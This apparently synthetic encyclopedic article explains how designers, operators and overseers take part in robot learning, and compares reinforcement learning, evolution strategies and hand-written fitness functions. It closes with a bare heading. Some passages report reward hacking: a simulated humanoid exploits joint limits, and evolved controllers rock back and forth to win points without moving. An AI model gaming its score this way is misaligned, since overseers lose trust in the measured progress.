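# Human involvement and autonomy in robot learning: reinforcement learning, evolution and co-evolution

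## The robot learning process and the jobs people do in it

Robot learning is the part of robotics in which a robot acquires its behaviour from experience, instead of repeating movements an engineer programmed in advance as an ordinary factory robot does. The robot makes an attempt, a rule scores it, and an algorithm uses the score to adjust the robot's controller, the program or neural network that turns sensor readings into actions. Researchers in reinforcement learning call the controller a policy. People have to set up this process and, on most physical robots, tend to it while it runs. Roboticists have looked for ways to automate that work since the early 1990s.

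### One round of learning

In the 1990s, the computer scientist Lisa Meeden trained Carbot, a modified toy car about 15 cm wide and 23 cm long, to find a light. Meeden and Kumar (1998) describe the set-up in *Trends in Evolutionary Robotics*. The car drove around a rectangular arena with a light in one corner. It had to keep moving, avoid the walls and head for the light until its light reading reached a maximum. The goal then switched, and the car had to get away from the light until the reading reached a minimum.

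The controller was a small neural network with seven inputs, five intermediate units and four outputs that set the motors. The inputs were two light sensors, three touch sensors at the front and one at the back, and a signal for whether the car should currently seek or avoid the light (Meyer, Husbands and Harvey, 2008, *Evolutionary Robotics*).

A round begins with the controller acting on the sensor readings. The network computes motor settings, the car moves a little, and the sensors take new readings. The trial ends after a set number of these steps or, in other designs, as soon as the robot succeeds or gets stuck. The score builds up during the trial. In Meeden's evolutionary runs, a program added or subtracted points after every action, depending on whether the car had reached its light goal, kept moving, touched anything, and moved the right way along the light gradient. The learning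 algorithm then changes the controller, here by adjusting the strengths of the connections in the network. Finally, someone or something puts the car back where a new trial can start, which roboticists call a reset.

Meeden ran these rounds in a simulator, a program that computes how the robot would move and what it would sense. Resetting the car there takes no effort because the program just overwrites its position. Meeden then tried the best networks on the real car, where learned behaviour often works less well (the simulation-to-reality gap).

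On a physical robot, resetting between attempts can decide whether learning works at all. Telrandhe and Sharma (2026), in *Practice Is Not Free*, built a low-cost robot arm with two controllers, one that places a cube in a tray and one that takes it out again, so each resets the scene for the other. A camera program finds the cube, a scheduler picks the matching task, the chosen controller drives the arm, and the camera program judges the result. At first, the arm did not return to a home position between attempts. The placing controller had succeeded on its own, but in the loop it failed five times out of five, because all its demonstrations started from the home position and each new attempt started wherever the last one had stopped. Adding a return movement of about five seconds fixed the problem.

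### Three ways of changing the controller

**Reinforcement learning** improves one policy using the rewards that follow its own actions. A reward function assigns a number to what the robot does, often at every time step. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) uses a simple reward function that gives 10 points for completing the task and subtracts 0.05 for every other step. A robot that succeeds on its 40th step gets 8.05 points in total, one that succeeds on its 100th step gets 5.05, and one that has not succeeded after 100 steps gets minus 5.

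**Evolutionary methods** test each member of a population of controllers or robot bodies, then build the next generation from modified copies of the best performers. The fitness function gives each member one score for a whole trial or lifetime, so individual actions don't need to be scored.

In **co-evolution**, one population's score depends on another population that is also evolving. Suppose a second population of controllers moved Carbot's lamp and gained fitness whenever the car failed to reach it. The car's task could then become harder without anyone redesigning it, although a person would still have written both fitness functions.

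Meeden trained Carbot both by reinforcement learning and by evolution, using the same network and task each time. Below, "score" means either reward or fitness wherever the difference between them does not matter.

### The jobs, and who does them

None of the three methods starts by itself. The table lists the work involved in robot learning, using the light-seeking car as an example.

| Job | What it means for the light-seeking car | Usual role |
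|---|---|---|
| Choose body and sensors | Decide on wheels, two light sensors and four touch sensors | Designer |
| Choose the task | Decide that the car should seek the light, then avoid it | Designer |
| Write the score | Set the points for following the light and for touching a wall | Designer |
| Build the training environment | Put up the arena and lamp, or program a simulator of them | Designer |
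| Tune the algorithm | Set the size of the population or the size of each change | Designer |
| Give demonstrations | Steer the car to the light by hand so that the network can copy | Operator |
| Reset | Carry the car back to its starting place | Operator |
| Judge success | Decide whether the car really reached the light | Operator |
| Intervene for safety | Free the car when it jams, or take over the steering | Operator or overseer |
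| Approve deployment | Test the finished controller and accept or reject it | Overseer |

The designer sets up the learning, the operator attends the robot while it learns, and the overseer has the authority to stop the robot or reject the result. One graduate student may well do all three jobs, but the roles need separate names because a method can eliminate the operator's work while adding to the designer's. For example, if a robot resets itself, somebody has to program the reset. The robot also needs a success detector, a program or model that uses sensor data to classify trials as successes or failures, and somebody has to measure how often the detector is wrong.

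Meeden and Kumar favour evolution but still give the designer several decisions to make, although the method has sometimes had a reputation for needing no designer. The designer chooses which parts of the network evolution may alter, how to represent the inputs and outputs, what body the robot has and what world it operates in. They add that once evolution has produced a working controller, a person has to analyse it to find out how it works, because nobody understood the solution beforehand.

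### Acting alone and improving alone

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Improves the Robot?*, distinguish execution autonomy, the ability to carry out a task without human help, from improvement autonomy, the ability to get better at tasks without people driving the process. They argue that robots have advanced much further in execution. A robot may sort parcels unaided while people collect and review its training data, diagnose unfamiliar failures, design the training pipeline and choose which update to adopt.

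Telrandhe and Sharma's arm had a fair amount of execution autonomy for a home-built arm, but no improvement autonomy. In its first unattended session it made 11 attempts in ten minutes, succeeded in six, and needed a person once. Nothing it did changed its two controllers, which were frozen. To retrain the controller that takes the cube out of the tray, the two researchers added 25 human demonstrations that started from states in which the robot had failed. Carbot is close to the reverse case. Its networks improved in the simulator without a teacher present, but the resulting toy car could only approach a lamp and back away from it.

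Zhou and colleagues count a change in a robot as improvement only if it persists into later attempts. A robot that drops a cup, replans and picks it up has adapted, but it has not learned if nothing carries over to later attempts. Their scale of self-improvement runs from L0 to L5, and a system stays at L0 if its lasting changes depend on people intervening or labelling results as it learns.

They also want the final measurement made by an independent evaluator, which they define as a set of tasks with a scoring rule that the learning process cannot read, train on or modify. Without one, a system that judges its own updates could learn to satisfy its own standard without improving at the task. This is a good reason to treat approval as a separate job from judging success during training, even when the same person does both.

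### Why roboticists wanted to remove the designer

The ambition comes from evolutionary robotics, a field that took shape in the early 1990s, largely at the University of Sussex and the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne. Harvey, Husbands and Cliff (1992), in *Issues in Evolutionary Robotics*, made an early case against designing robot control systems by hand. Cliff, Harvey and Husbands (1993), in *Explorations in Evolutionary Robotics*, set out the reasoning at length. Engineers of the time built mobile robots from separate modules, each responsible for one behaviour such as following a wall. The designer had to foresee how the modules would affect one another, both inside the controller and through the world. The number of possible interactions between pairs of modules rises from ten with five modules to 190 with twenty. Cliff and colleagues concluded that hand design would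 probably become too difficult as robots grew more sophisticated, and proposed that people should supply only a measure of performance and let selection find the controller.

They also worried about bias, because a designer who supplies high-level building blocks has already decided what a solution may look like. They therefore wanted evolution to work on the lowest-level parts available.

One of the Sussex experiments supports them. The team evolved a controller for a camera that hung from a frame and had to move towards a rectangle while avoiding a triangle. Floreano, Mondada and colleagues report in *Evolution of Embodied Intelligence* that the evolved controllers used only two groups of pixels. They swept the camera from right to left and told the shapes apart by when each group became active. The triangle activated both groups together, while the rectangle activated the upper group first.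 Most engineers would have started by analysing the whole picture. The experiment shows a working solution that a designer could easily have ruled out, though a single result with two shapes in a small box cannot show that designer bias generally holds robots back.

The claim that hand design would not scale was a forecast, and other roboticists disagreed with the proposed remedy. Meeden and Kumar report that many presenters at a 1996 workshop on robot learning thought learning from scratch was too inefficient for any problem of reasonable complexity. These presenters wanted to use learning only for the parts of a system that the designer did not know how to engineer. But there was a financial motive for using learning more widely, since programming made up a third of the cost of an industrial robot system, even in the orderly conditions of a factory.

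The Lausanne group's first experiments in evolutionary robotics still depended on human design, although Dario Floreano, a member of the group, described the field as a way for robots to develop their own skills "without human intervention". In these experiments a wheeled robot 6 cm across, the Khepera, learned to drive around a maze over about two days of continuous running. A cable from the ceiling powered it through rotating contacts, and a computer bred and tested the controllers, so an operator was largely unnecessary. But before the run began, the researchers had decided that fitness should reward straight movement and distance from obstacles.

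### Why people want it now

Today, the motive for making robot learning more autonomous is mostly to save human labour. Many current robots learn first by copying people, and someone has to produce the behaviour for them to copy. *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes a man who can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee through a remotely controlled robot. *Sensors, head-mounted cameras, recordings* (Viola Zhou, 2026) reports that the industry in China is mobilising large numbers of people for this kind of data collection. *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (NPR, 2026) describes a textile factory in Karur, India, where workers wear cameras that record their hands. One of them, Shoba Kirubakaran, earns $90 a month and learned from the reporter what the recordings were for.

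Good demonstrations can also be hard to produce. In *Leveraging Human-In-The-Loop Demonstrations in Reinforcement Learning for Digital Twin-Driven Robot Flexibility* (2026), an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset steered a simulated robot past obstacles, with five seconds for each attempt. The operator needed 230 attempts over 35 minutes to produce ten complete demonstrations that met the standard. These figures come from one person with only occasional experience of virtual reality, so the ratio will differ elsewhere, but they show that "ten demonstrations" can represent many more attempts.

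Supervising a robot that practises by itself also takes effort. Roboticists call it an intervention when a person takes over, corrects or rescues the robot during learning. *Q-OIL* (2026) reports a study in which eight people, all familiar with remote control of robots, watched simulated robots learn three tasks. They could step in whenever they saw fit, and tended to do so when progress stalled. Relative to the length of an ideal solution, interventions took more effort than demonstrations for all eight. By the study's estimate, the human action was better than the robot's in only 52 to 70% of corrections.

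People keep the robot safe, but their fatigue, slow reactions and cost limit how long it can train and how many robots can train at once. Liu et al. (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, call this a "human bottleneck". Automatic supervision reduces the bottleneck but does not remove it. *UniIntervene* (2026), a system that intervenes in place of a person, still relies on people for rare or unsafe failures and for situations unlike those in its training data.

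### What can happen to a job

A single system can automate some human work and leave the rest to people. Su, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Pretraining to Proficiency*, start with a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that takes images and an instruction and outputs robot actions. The model completes most steps of a long task, such as putting earbuds into their case, but fails at a few. People identify these weak steps and specify where each one starts, what counts as success and how far the robot may depart from the original model's movements. Coding agents, which are language models that write and revise software, use these specifications to write programs that detect success and handle resets. The robot then practises only the weak steps. Full-task success rose from 32% to 61% on a two-armed robot and from 50% to 95% on a single arm.

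Nobody corrects the robot's movements during that practice, whereas several earlier methods relied on an operator to do so. A program now does most of the work of judging success, although a person still checks its results on the earbud task. People now do more of their work at the start, where they choose the weak steps, write the specifications and review the agents' code by checking its decisions on recorded attempts. They also still restore the scene when the robot cannot. A claim that a robot learns "without human intervention" could describe any of these changes, which have very different consequences for who controls the robot. For each job in the table, it therefore matters whether a method eliminates the job, moves it to another person or stage, or gives it to another machine that somebody must check.

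## How reinforcement learning and evolution turn a score into behaviour

A score alone doesn't specify how a robot can do better. If Carbot finishes a trial with 40 points, the learning algorithm still has to work out which network connections to strengthen or weaken. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Reinforcement learning assigns credit to individual actions within a trial, while evolution assigns it to whole controllers. That difference explains much of what each method requires from the designer.

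### Policy gradients

An action often pays off long after the robot takes it. Elfwing (2007), in *Embodied Evolution of Learning Ability*, gives the example of a chess game that ends after 40 moves: how much credit should move 20 get for the result? Reinforcement learning credits each action with the discounted return, which is the sum of the rewards that follow it, with later rewards counting for less:

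Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. A reward of 10 points that arrives 20 steps later adds 1.2 to the return if γ is 0.9, and 8.2 if γ is 0.99.

In a policy gradient method, the policy gives every possible action a probability and the robot picks among the actions at random. The simplest version is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets it out in three steps. The robot completes a trial, the algorithm computes the return for each time step, and it then changes the connection strengths, written θ:

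θ ← θ + α Σₜ Gₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy chooses action aₜ in situation sₜ. ∇ gives the direction in which to move the connection strengths to make that action more likely, and α scales the move. Actions with higher returns therefore produce larger moves. Computing the direction requires a differentiable policy, whose probabilities change smoothly with the connection strengths. The algorithm doesn't need such a formula for the world, because it only has to run the robot and record the rewards.

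Returns are noisy because they also depend on luck and on everything the robot does later. To reduce the noise, the algorithm predicts the return from each situation with a value function, V(s), and subtracts this prediction from the actual return. The difference, called the advantage, replaces Gₜ in the formula, so an action becomes more likely only if the return was higher than predicted. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that the subtraction doesn't bias the update. The prediction depends on the situation and not on the action, so its effect averages out to zero.

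The value function is usually a second neural network, the critic, which has to learn from the same trials. In *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (1999) proved that a method of this kind converges to a locally optimal policy, one that no small change would improve.

PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a popular later method, also limits how far one update can move the policy. Milano and Nolfi (2022), in *Qualitative Differences Between Evolutionary Strategies and Reinforcement Learning Methods*, set the limit at 0.2. If an action turned out well, raising its probability beyond 1.2 times the old value in that update then does not increase the objective that PPO maximizes.

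### Genetic algorithms and evolution strategies

A genetic algorithm starts with a population of random genomes. For Carbot, a genome could be a list of the network's connection strengths. The computer tests a controller built from each genome, then selects parents. The chance of selection might be proportional to fitness, so that three controllers with fitness 6, 3 and 1 would have a 60%, 30% and 10% chance of being picked. The computer swaps sections of the genomes between pairs of parents, makes a few random changes (mutations) and tests the new generation. The cycle continues until a controller is good enough or the number of generations reaches the designer's limit.

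Evolution strategies usually work on lists of real numbers, which suits neural networks. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, revived interest in them with a version now known as OpenAI-ES. It keeps one central controller with connection strengths θ and makes n copies of it, adding different random noise to each. Each copy runs for one trial and receives one total score, F. The central controller then moves towards the noise that did well:

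θ ← θ + α · (1/(nσ)) Σᵢ F(θ + σεᵢ) εᵢ

Here εᵢ is the random noise for copy i and σ sets its size. If a copy with a stronger left-turn connection scores well, the sum strengthens that connection. Copies that score badly contribute less to the sum.

An evolution strategy looks more like a policy gradient than like breeding, and Salimans and colleagues point out the similarity between the first two. Both methods try random variations and move towards the ones that scored well. A policy gradient varies the actions, while an evolution strategy varies the controller's connections. CMA-ES, an older evolution strategy, also learns which connections should change together.

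### The same two trials, used twice

Suppose a simplified Carbot has only two weights. One sets how likely the car is to turn towards the light when the light is on its left, and the other does the same for the right. For a weight w, the chance is 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ). Both weights start at zero, so the car turns towards the light half the time. A trial has two steps, with the light first on the left and then on the right. Each turn towards the light earns one point.

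The car gets both kinds of randomness so that both methods can use the same trials. Before each trial, a program changes each of the two weights by 0.2, and the car then picks its turns at random. In trial 1 the program raises the left weight and lowers the right, and in trial 2 it does the reverse.

| Trial | Side of the light | Nudge to that weight | Chance of turning towards it | What the car did | Reward | Points from here to the end |
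|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | +0.2 | 0.55 | Turned towards it | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | Right | −0.2 | 0.45 | Turned towards it | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Left | −0.2 | 0.45 | Turned away | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | Right | +0.2 | 0.55 | Turned towards it | 1 | 1 |

The evolution strategy uses only the nudges and the two totals, 2 points and 1 point. With σ at 0.2 and ε at +1 or −1, its estimate is (2 × 1 + 1 × −1) / (2 × 0.2) = 2.5 for the left weight and (2 × −1 + 1 × 1) / (2 × 0.2) = −2.5 for the right weight. The update therefore lowers the right weight, although the car turned towards the right-hand light in both trials and earned a point each time. Trial 1 had the better total and happened to have the lower right weight, and the total doesn't show whether that lower weight contributed to the score.

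The policy gradient uses the whole table. The direction term is 1 minus the chance of turning towards the light when the robot turns towards it, and the negative of that chance when the robot turns away. Multiplying each term by the points that followed and averaging over the two trials gives (0.45 × 2 − 0.45 × 1) / 2 = 0.225 for the left weight and (0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × 1) / 2 = 0.5 for the right, so both weights go up, as they should.

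This estimate still gives the wrong turn in trial 2 credit for the point that came afterwards. Suppose a learned value function predicts 1 point from the start of a trial and half a point from the second step. Subtracting these predictions leaves the wrong turn with no credit and changes the estimates to 0.225 and 0.25. The correct value is just under 0.25 for each weight.

The evolution strategy would reach the same answer over many trials, and different nudges would have worked better here. If trial 1 had raised both weights and trial 2 had lowered both, the same scores would have given 2.5 for each. But the strategy needs more trials to average out the effects of chance. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto raised this objection in their textbook on reinforcement learning, which *Framework for Learning and Control in the Classical and Quantum Domains* (2023) quotes. They argue that evolutionary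 methods ignore which situations an individual met in its lifetime and which actions it chose.

Long trials shift the balance towards evolution. Salimans and colleagues show that the noise in a simple policy gradient grows almost in proportion to the number of steps when individual actions are only weakly related to the final score. The noise in an evolution strategy doesn't depend on the number of steps. Discounting and value functions reduce the noise in reinforcement learning, but they can bias the result if actions have long-lasting effects.

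### What each method asks of the designer

| Decision | Policy gradient | Evolution |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Reward at each step, or only at the end | One total per trial |
| Controller | Differentiable, with a probability for each action | Anything with parameters that can vary |
| Exploration | Amount of randomness in the actions | Size and kind of changes to the genome |
| Experience per update | Number of steps to collect | Population size and trials per member |
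| Encoding | What the network receives and puts out | The same, plus what each number in the genome stands for |
| Other settings | Discount factor, learning rate, critic | Selection rule, mutation rate, sometimes a learning rate |

Evolution places fewer restrictions on the type of controller. *Utilizing Evolution Strategies to Train Transformers in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that evolution strategies can train models with discrete or otherwise non-differentiable parts. For example, a designer could evolve a controller made of if-then rules, which an ordinary policy gradient could not train directly.

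The drawback is that small random changes to the controller have to produce usefully different behaviour. Salimans and colleagues found the method brittle without changes to the network. On Atari video games, some randomly altered networks took the same action whatever was on the screen, so the researchers had to add a step that normalised the signals inside the network. For simulated hopping and swimming robots, they split each motor command into ten levels to get enough variety.

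Population size is also hard to set in advance. Pagliuca, Milano and Nolfi (2019), in *Efficacy of Modern Neuro-Evolutionary Strategies for Continuous Control Optimization*, trained five simulated walking robots with populations of 40, 100, 200 and 500, keeping the total amount of experience the same. Four of the robots did at least as well with 40 as with 500. The fifth, a humanoid, scored about 1,867 with a population of 500 and less than 200 with any of the smaller populations.

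Reinforcement learning is also sensitive to its own settings. Refaei Afshar, Vanschoren and colleagues (2022) say in *Automated Reinforcement Learning* that even small changes to the settings or the network can greatly affect whether learning succeeds. In an early experiment of Elfwing's, for example, it seemed that two robots could learn to approach each other only if each repeated its actions for several steps at a time. The repetition was unnecessary once Elfwing switched to a different learning algorithm and a finer description of the robot's situation.

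### Does one number per trial make evolution more autonomous?

One argument for evolution is that a designer who only has to score whole trials doesn't need to know which steps lead to success. Milano and Nolfi found some support for this when they trained simulated robots to walk, with and without a bonus for staying upright. Without the bonus, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker both learned to walk with OpenAI-ES, but fell over after a few steps with PPO. With PPO, the designer therefore had to know that a robot must be able to stand before it can walk.

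But SAC, another reinforcement learning method, learned to walk without the bonus in most runs, so not all reinforcement learning has this weakness. Milano and Nolfi suggest that it comes partly from PPO's heavy randomness early in training, since a robot whose joints keep jerking at random has to learn balance first.

Designers who used evolution also had to write detailed scores. When Pagliuca and colleagues gave OpenAI-ES the standard rewards designed for reinforcement learning, most of the robots found a stable posture and stood still, because the rewards included a bonus for staying upright. A score for forward speed alone worked well for the hopper and the walker, but a four-legged robot needed a score with four components and the humanoid needed one with six. One of the six was added because the humanoid had learned to force its joints past their limits, which made the simulator fling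 it forward before it fell.

"One number per trial" describes what the algorithm receives, but the designer may have written a more detailed rule. In many current experiments, as in Meeden's evolutionary runs, that number is the sum of points for single actions, so the designer writes the same step-by-step rule for evolution as for reinforcement learning. A reinforcement learner can also work with a single reward at the end of a trial, although it then has more trouble telling which actions led to it. Scoring only the whole trial saves the designer work mainly when they can measure the final result but can't say what progress towards it looks like.

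Evolution uses simpler input but often needs more trials. Salimans and colleagues compared OpenAI-ES with TRPO, a forerunner of PPO, on six simulated control tasks. To match TRPO's final performance, evolution needed 7.9 times as much experience on the two-legged walker and 6.9 times as much on the hopper. It needed less than TRPO on three of the other tasks, including 0.3 times as much for a swimming robot. The researchers could also run the trials in parallel, which cut the training time for a simulated humanoid from about 11 hours on one 18-core machine to 10 minutes on 1,440 cores. A laboratory with one physical robot has to run its physical trials one at a time.

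Luck is another problem. Milano and Nolfi used a simulated volleyball game in which a beginner's score depends mostly on where the ball starts. PPO learned quickly because its value function can predict which starts are hard and adjust for them. OpenAI-ES failed until the researchers followed each launch with its mirror image, so that both sides received the same balls. This change corrected manually for differences that PPO's value function adjusts for automatically.

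Evolution can work with a simpler score than reinforcement learning, but the designer must often put the effort saved into choosing the encoding and population size and arranging fair trials.

### A direct comparison from 2026

Godin-Dubois, Yaman and Kononova (2026), in *Benefits of Low-Cost Bio-Inspiration in the Age of Overparametrization*, compared CMA-ES and PPO on one simulated four-legged robot that sensed only the positions of its eight joints. Each method had the same budget of 10,000 ten-second trials (2 million time steps), and the researchers repeated every condition ten times. One such run would take about 28 hours on a physical robot, excluding resets.

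The experiments used three scores. The first rewarded forward speed, the second also penalised strong motor commands and hard contact with the ground, and the third rewarded a steady gait at a target speed and height. PPO received the reward for each step separately, while CMA-ES received the sum.

They also varied the controller, using both methods to train ordinary neural networks of different sizes. They used CMA-ES to train central pattern generators as well, linked oscillators that produce rhythmic movement by design. PPO had no ready-made way to train these. The table gives the score of the best design in each group.

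| Method and controller | Speed | Economical movement | Steady gait |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES, pattern generator | 0.63 | 117.34 | 11.22 |
| CMA-ES, neural network | 0.90 | 80.78 | 12.69 |
| PPO, neural network | 0.93 | −0.23 | 11.19 |

The differences in speed and steady gait were not statistically significant. PPO failed almost completely on economical movement, even though that score came from a standard reinforcement learning benchmark. Godin-Dubois and colleagues think the penalty for large movements was too heavy during the first steps of learning.

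The result favours evolution on this robot, but only with off-the-shelf settings. PPO used settings recommended for a similar benchmark robot, which has 105 sensor readings, while this one has eight. Pagliuca and colleagues had already argued that a fair comparison needs a separate score for each method. *Bio-Inspired Plastic Neural Networks for Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Complex Animal-Inspired Robots* (2025) leaves out a comparison with PPO for this reason.

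The choice of controller mattered about as much as the choice of algorithm. The largest pattern generator has 36 adjustable numbers, while PPO's fastest network has 10,065, including its critic. The pattern generator can be so small because people built the rhythm of walking into it. It receives no sensor input, so it cannot adjust its gait when the robot hits something.

The ranking differs on other tasks. *When Does Neuroevolution Outcompete Reinforcement Learning in Transfer Learning Tasks?* (2025) compared PPO with NEAT, a genetic algorithm that evolves a network's structure as well as its connections. PPO did much better when a simulated running robot had to cross obstacles, although the robot ran at them without adjusting and often flipped over. On a difficult version of another task, PPO failed badly, while NEAT's performance declined more gradually.

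### Learning inside evolution

Designers can also combine the two methods. Usually, each robot learns by reinforcement during its lifetime, and an outer evolutionary loop selects among robots by how well they perform after learning. Researchers call the process Darwinian if offspring inherit only what their parents started with, and Lamarckian if they also inherit what their parents learned.

*Embodied Co-Design for Rapidly Evolving Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes robot body design as two nested searches. The inner search finds the best controller for a given body, and the outer search finds the body whose best controller scores highest. *Generative Evolutionary Design of Voxel-Based Soft Robots with Provable Optimality* (2026) follows this pattern. PPO trains a controller for each simulated soft body, and the total reward becomes the body's fitness. Both searches therefore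 use the same reward function, so a mistake in it affects both.

Evolution can also tune the learner's settings. *EvoRL* (2025) reports an experiment with population-based training, which trains many learners at once and replaces the settings of weak ones with altered copies of the strong ones' settings. This method clearly outperformed 128 PPO learners that all used the same common settings. The designer no longer has to find one good combination by hand, but still has to choose which settings may vary and provide enough computing power to train the whole population.

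In *Darwinian embodied evolution of the learning ability for survival*, Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya (2007) went further and let evolution adjust the rewards. The experiments used the Cyber Rodent, a wheeled robot 22 cm long with a camera, a magnetic jaw for picking up battery packs and an infrared port for exchanging genomes with other robots. Each robot learned two behaviours by reinforcement, finding batteries and mating. Evolution changed the rule for switching between them, the learning settings and the extra rewards that guided the robot towards each goal.

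The robots reproduced by exchanging genomes with one another, without a central program ranking them by fitness. A robot's chance of leaving offspring depended on how much energy it had at the time. Several virtual individuals took turns controlling each robot, because a few robots would otherwise make too small a population. In simulation, this method worked about as well as ordinary selection by a central program. The best solutions then learned about equally well on two real robots.

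The evolved rewards made learning much faster. On a standard test in which an underpowered car must climb a hill, the best combination of rewards and settings improved initial performance more than tenfold and reached a reliable policy more than 60 times as fast. Random exploration almost disappeared because the rewards already guided the learner. Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya (2008), in *Co-evolution of shaping rewards and meta-parameters in reinforcement learning*, also transferred evolved rewards and settings to a real robot that searched for batteries. These figures exclude the many lifetimes of learning that evolution needed to find the rewards, nearly all of them in simulation. *Emergence of Polymorphic Mating Strategies in Robot Colonies*, a later study with simulated Cyber Rodents, reports that running hundreds of generations on the real robots was infeasible.

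Kanagawa and Doya (2024) continued this line of work in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, using simulated agents that inherit a mutated copy of their parent's reward function and learn from it throughout their lives. Agents that manage their energy well live longer and have more offspring, and positive rewards for food evolved as a result.

These systems spare designers much of the work of writing rewards, but they make survival and reproduction the standard of success, and few people want robots for those purposes. A designer who wanted Cyber Rodents to sort parcels would have to make energy or offspring depend on sorting, which would mean writing a fitness function again.

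## Hand-written scores and how much of the solution they contain

A designer can give a light-seeking robot points only for reaching the lamp, or points for every turn toward it. Evolution may produce a working controller either way, but a designer who rewards the turns has already worked out how to find the light. *Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics* (Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis, 2008) surveys the field's experiments on real robots and sorts the scores by how much the designer had to know about the solution beforehand. It counts an experiment as more advanced if the robot learns a harder task from a score that contains less of the answer.

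### Seven classes of fitness function

The classification distinguishes between rewarding how a robot acts and rewarding what it achieves. A behavioural term in the score rewards a way of acting, such as turning when a front sensor detects a wall. An aggregate term rewards a result, such as ending the trial at the lamp, however the robot managed it. The table lists the seven classes, with a possible score for Carbot in each.

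| Class | Prior knowledge | A score for the light-seeking car | What the designer assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Very high | Minus the difference between the network's motor commands and those of a person who steered the car | The right movement for every sensor reading |
| Behavioural | High | One point for each step in which the car turns towards its brighter sensor | A rule that links sensors to motors |
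| Functional incremental | Moderate to high | Points for driving straight at first, then points for bright light readings | Which skills the car needs, and in what order |
| Tailored | Moderate | The arena's length squared, minus the square of the final distance to the lamp | Being closer is always better |
| Environmental incremental | Moderate | One point for reaching the lamp, first in an empty arena and later among walls | Which arenas prepare the car for harder ones |
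| Competitive | Very low to moderate | One point for reaching the lamp before a rival car | Beating the rival takes the skill the designer wants |
| Aggregate | Very low | One point for reaching the lamp, otherwise nothing | What counts as reaching it |

With training data, the car can at best copy the person who supplied it. A designer who could supply the right movement for every situation could often have programmed the controller directly. The behavioural score leaves more of the solution open, but the car could earn points by weaving from side to side without ever reaching its destination.

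The tailored score in the table comes from an experiment by Parker and Georgescu, which Nelson and colleagues describe. It looks neutral but can mislead when there are walls. Suppose the arena is 200 cm long. One car ends its trial stuck against a wall with the lamp 20 cm away on the other side, and scores 40,000 − 400 = 39,600. Another has driven around the wall and is 60 cm from the lamp with a clear path ahead, but scores only 40,000 − 3,600 = 36,400. Selection would favour the stuck car. In the experiment, the best program after 350 generations in simulation still found the lamp in all 15 trials with the physical robot, in an arena where many obstacles hid the light.

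Behavioural and tailored functions were by far the most common in the survey, and designers developed them by trial and error. Meeden's score for Carbot was tailored because it rewarded both reaching the goal and particular ways of driving.

More knowledge in the score doesn't reliably produce a better robot. In one experiment from the survey, Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and colleagues evolved a box-pushing robot with four different scores. The simplest rewarded the distance the box had moved, minus half the final distance between box and robot. The others added step-by-step measurements or specified sensor readings and wheel speeds. All four worked, and the simplest gave the best controllers. Nelson and colleagues caution that the differences were too weak statistically to generalise from.

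### An obstacle-avoidance score, term by term

One behavioural score became a model for many later experiments. Floreano and his colleague Francesco Mondada used it in the Khepera maze experiment. Floreano, in *Reducing Human Design and Increasing Adaptability in Evolutionary Robotics*, gives the score for each time step as:

f = V · (1 − √Δv) · (1 − i)

V is the average speed of the two wheels, whichever way they turn. Δv is the difference between the wheel speeds, with forward and backward given opposite signs. The last variable, i, is the reading of the most active proximity sensor, which rises as the robot approaches an object. All three run from 0 to 1, and the computer averages f over the trial.

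A robot that drives at half speed with a wheel difference of 0.04 and a sensor reading of 0.3 scores 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.28 for that step. Because the formula uses the square root of the wheel difference, even a gentle curve with a difference of 0.04 lowers the score by 20%. Lund and Miglino later squared the difference instead, which shrinks the reduction to 0.16%, and their robots also learned to drive around without collisions.

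Because the formula multiplies its terms, a zero in any one makes the whole score zero. Floreano explains that without the speed term, a robot could get the maximum score by standing still far from any wall. Without the wheel-difference term, it could spin on the spot at top speed, and without the sensor term, it would drive straight ahead until it crashed.

Some of the evolved behaviour was not specified in the formula. The robot is round and V ignores direction, yet the best controllers always drove with the side holding six of the eight sensors facing forward. Robots that drove the other way got stuck on obstacles they couldn't detect. The best robots also evolved to drive below top speed, because faster ones hit walls before their sensors updated.

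Floreano and Mondada then dropped the term for straight driving and changed the robot's surroundings. They gave the robot a simulated battery that lasted 50 steps and put a recharging area under a lamp in one corner of the arena. The robot earned essentially nothing while recharging, but a recharge let it live for up to 150 steps and so earn more elsewhere. After 240 generations of about 40 minutes each, almost a week in total, the best robots explored the arena and returned to the corner only when the battery was nearly empty.

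The score had no term for returning to the corner, so it contained less of the solution than the earlier one. But the researchers had put the lamp above the charger, painted the floor there black, and given the robot sensors for light, floor colour and battery level. Much of the knowledge missing from the score was now in the arena and the robot's body, where Nelson and colleagues' classification doesn't measure it.

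Removing a term can also open a loophole. Godzik, Schoenauer and Sebag (2003), in *Evolving Symbolic Controllers*, left out the sensor term and ended the trial whenever the robot hit something. Their simulator had no inertia, so a robot could get a top score without going anywhere by switching between full speed forward and full speed backward at every step. Half of the runs with one type of controller ended in this form of reward hacking. The researchers then gave points only for forward movement. Ordinary neural networks showed this behavior only when they had more than 20 intermediate units and a wider range of connection strengths, so a loophole that doesn't affect one controller may still appear with a more capable one.

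### The bootstrap problem

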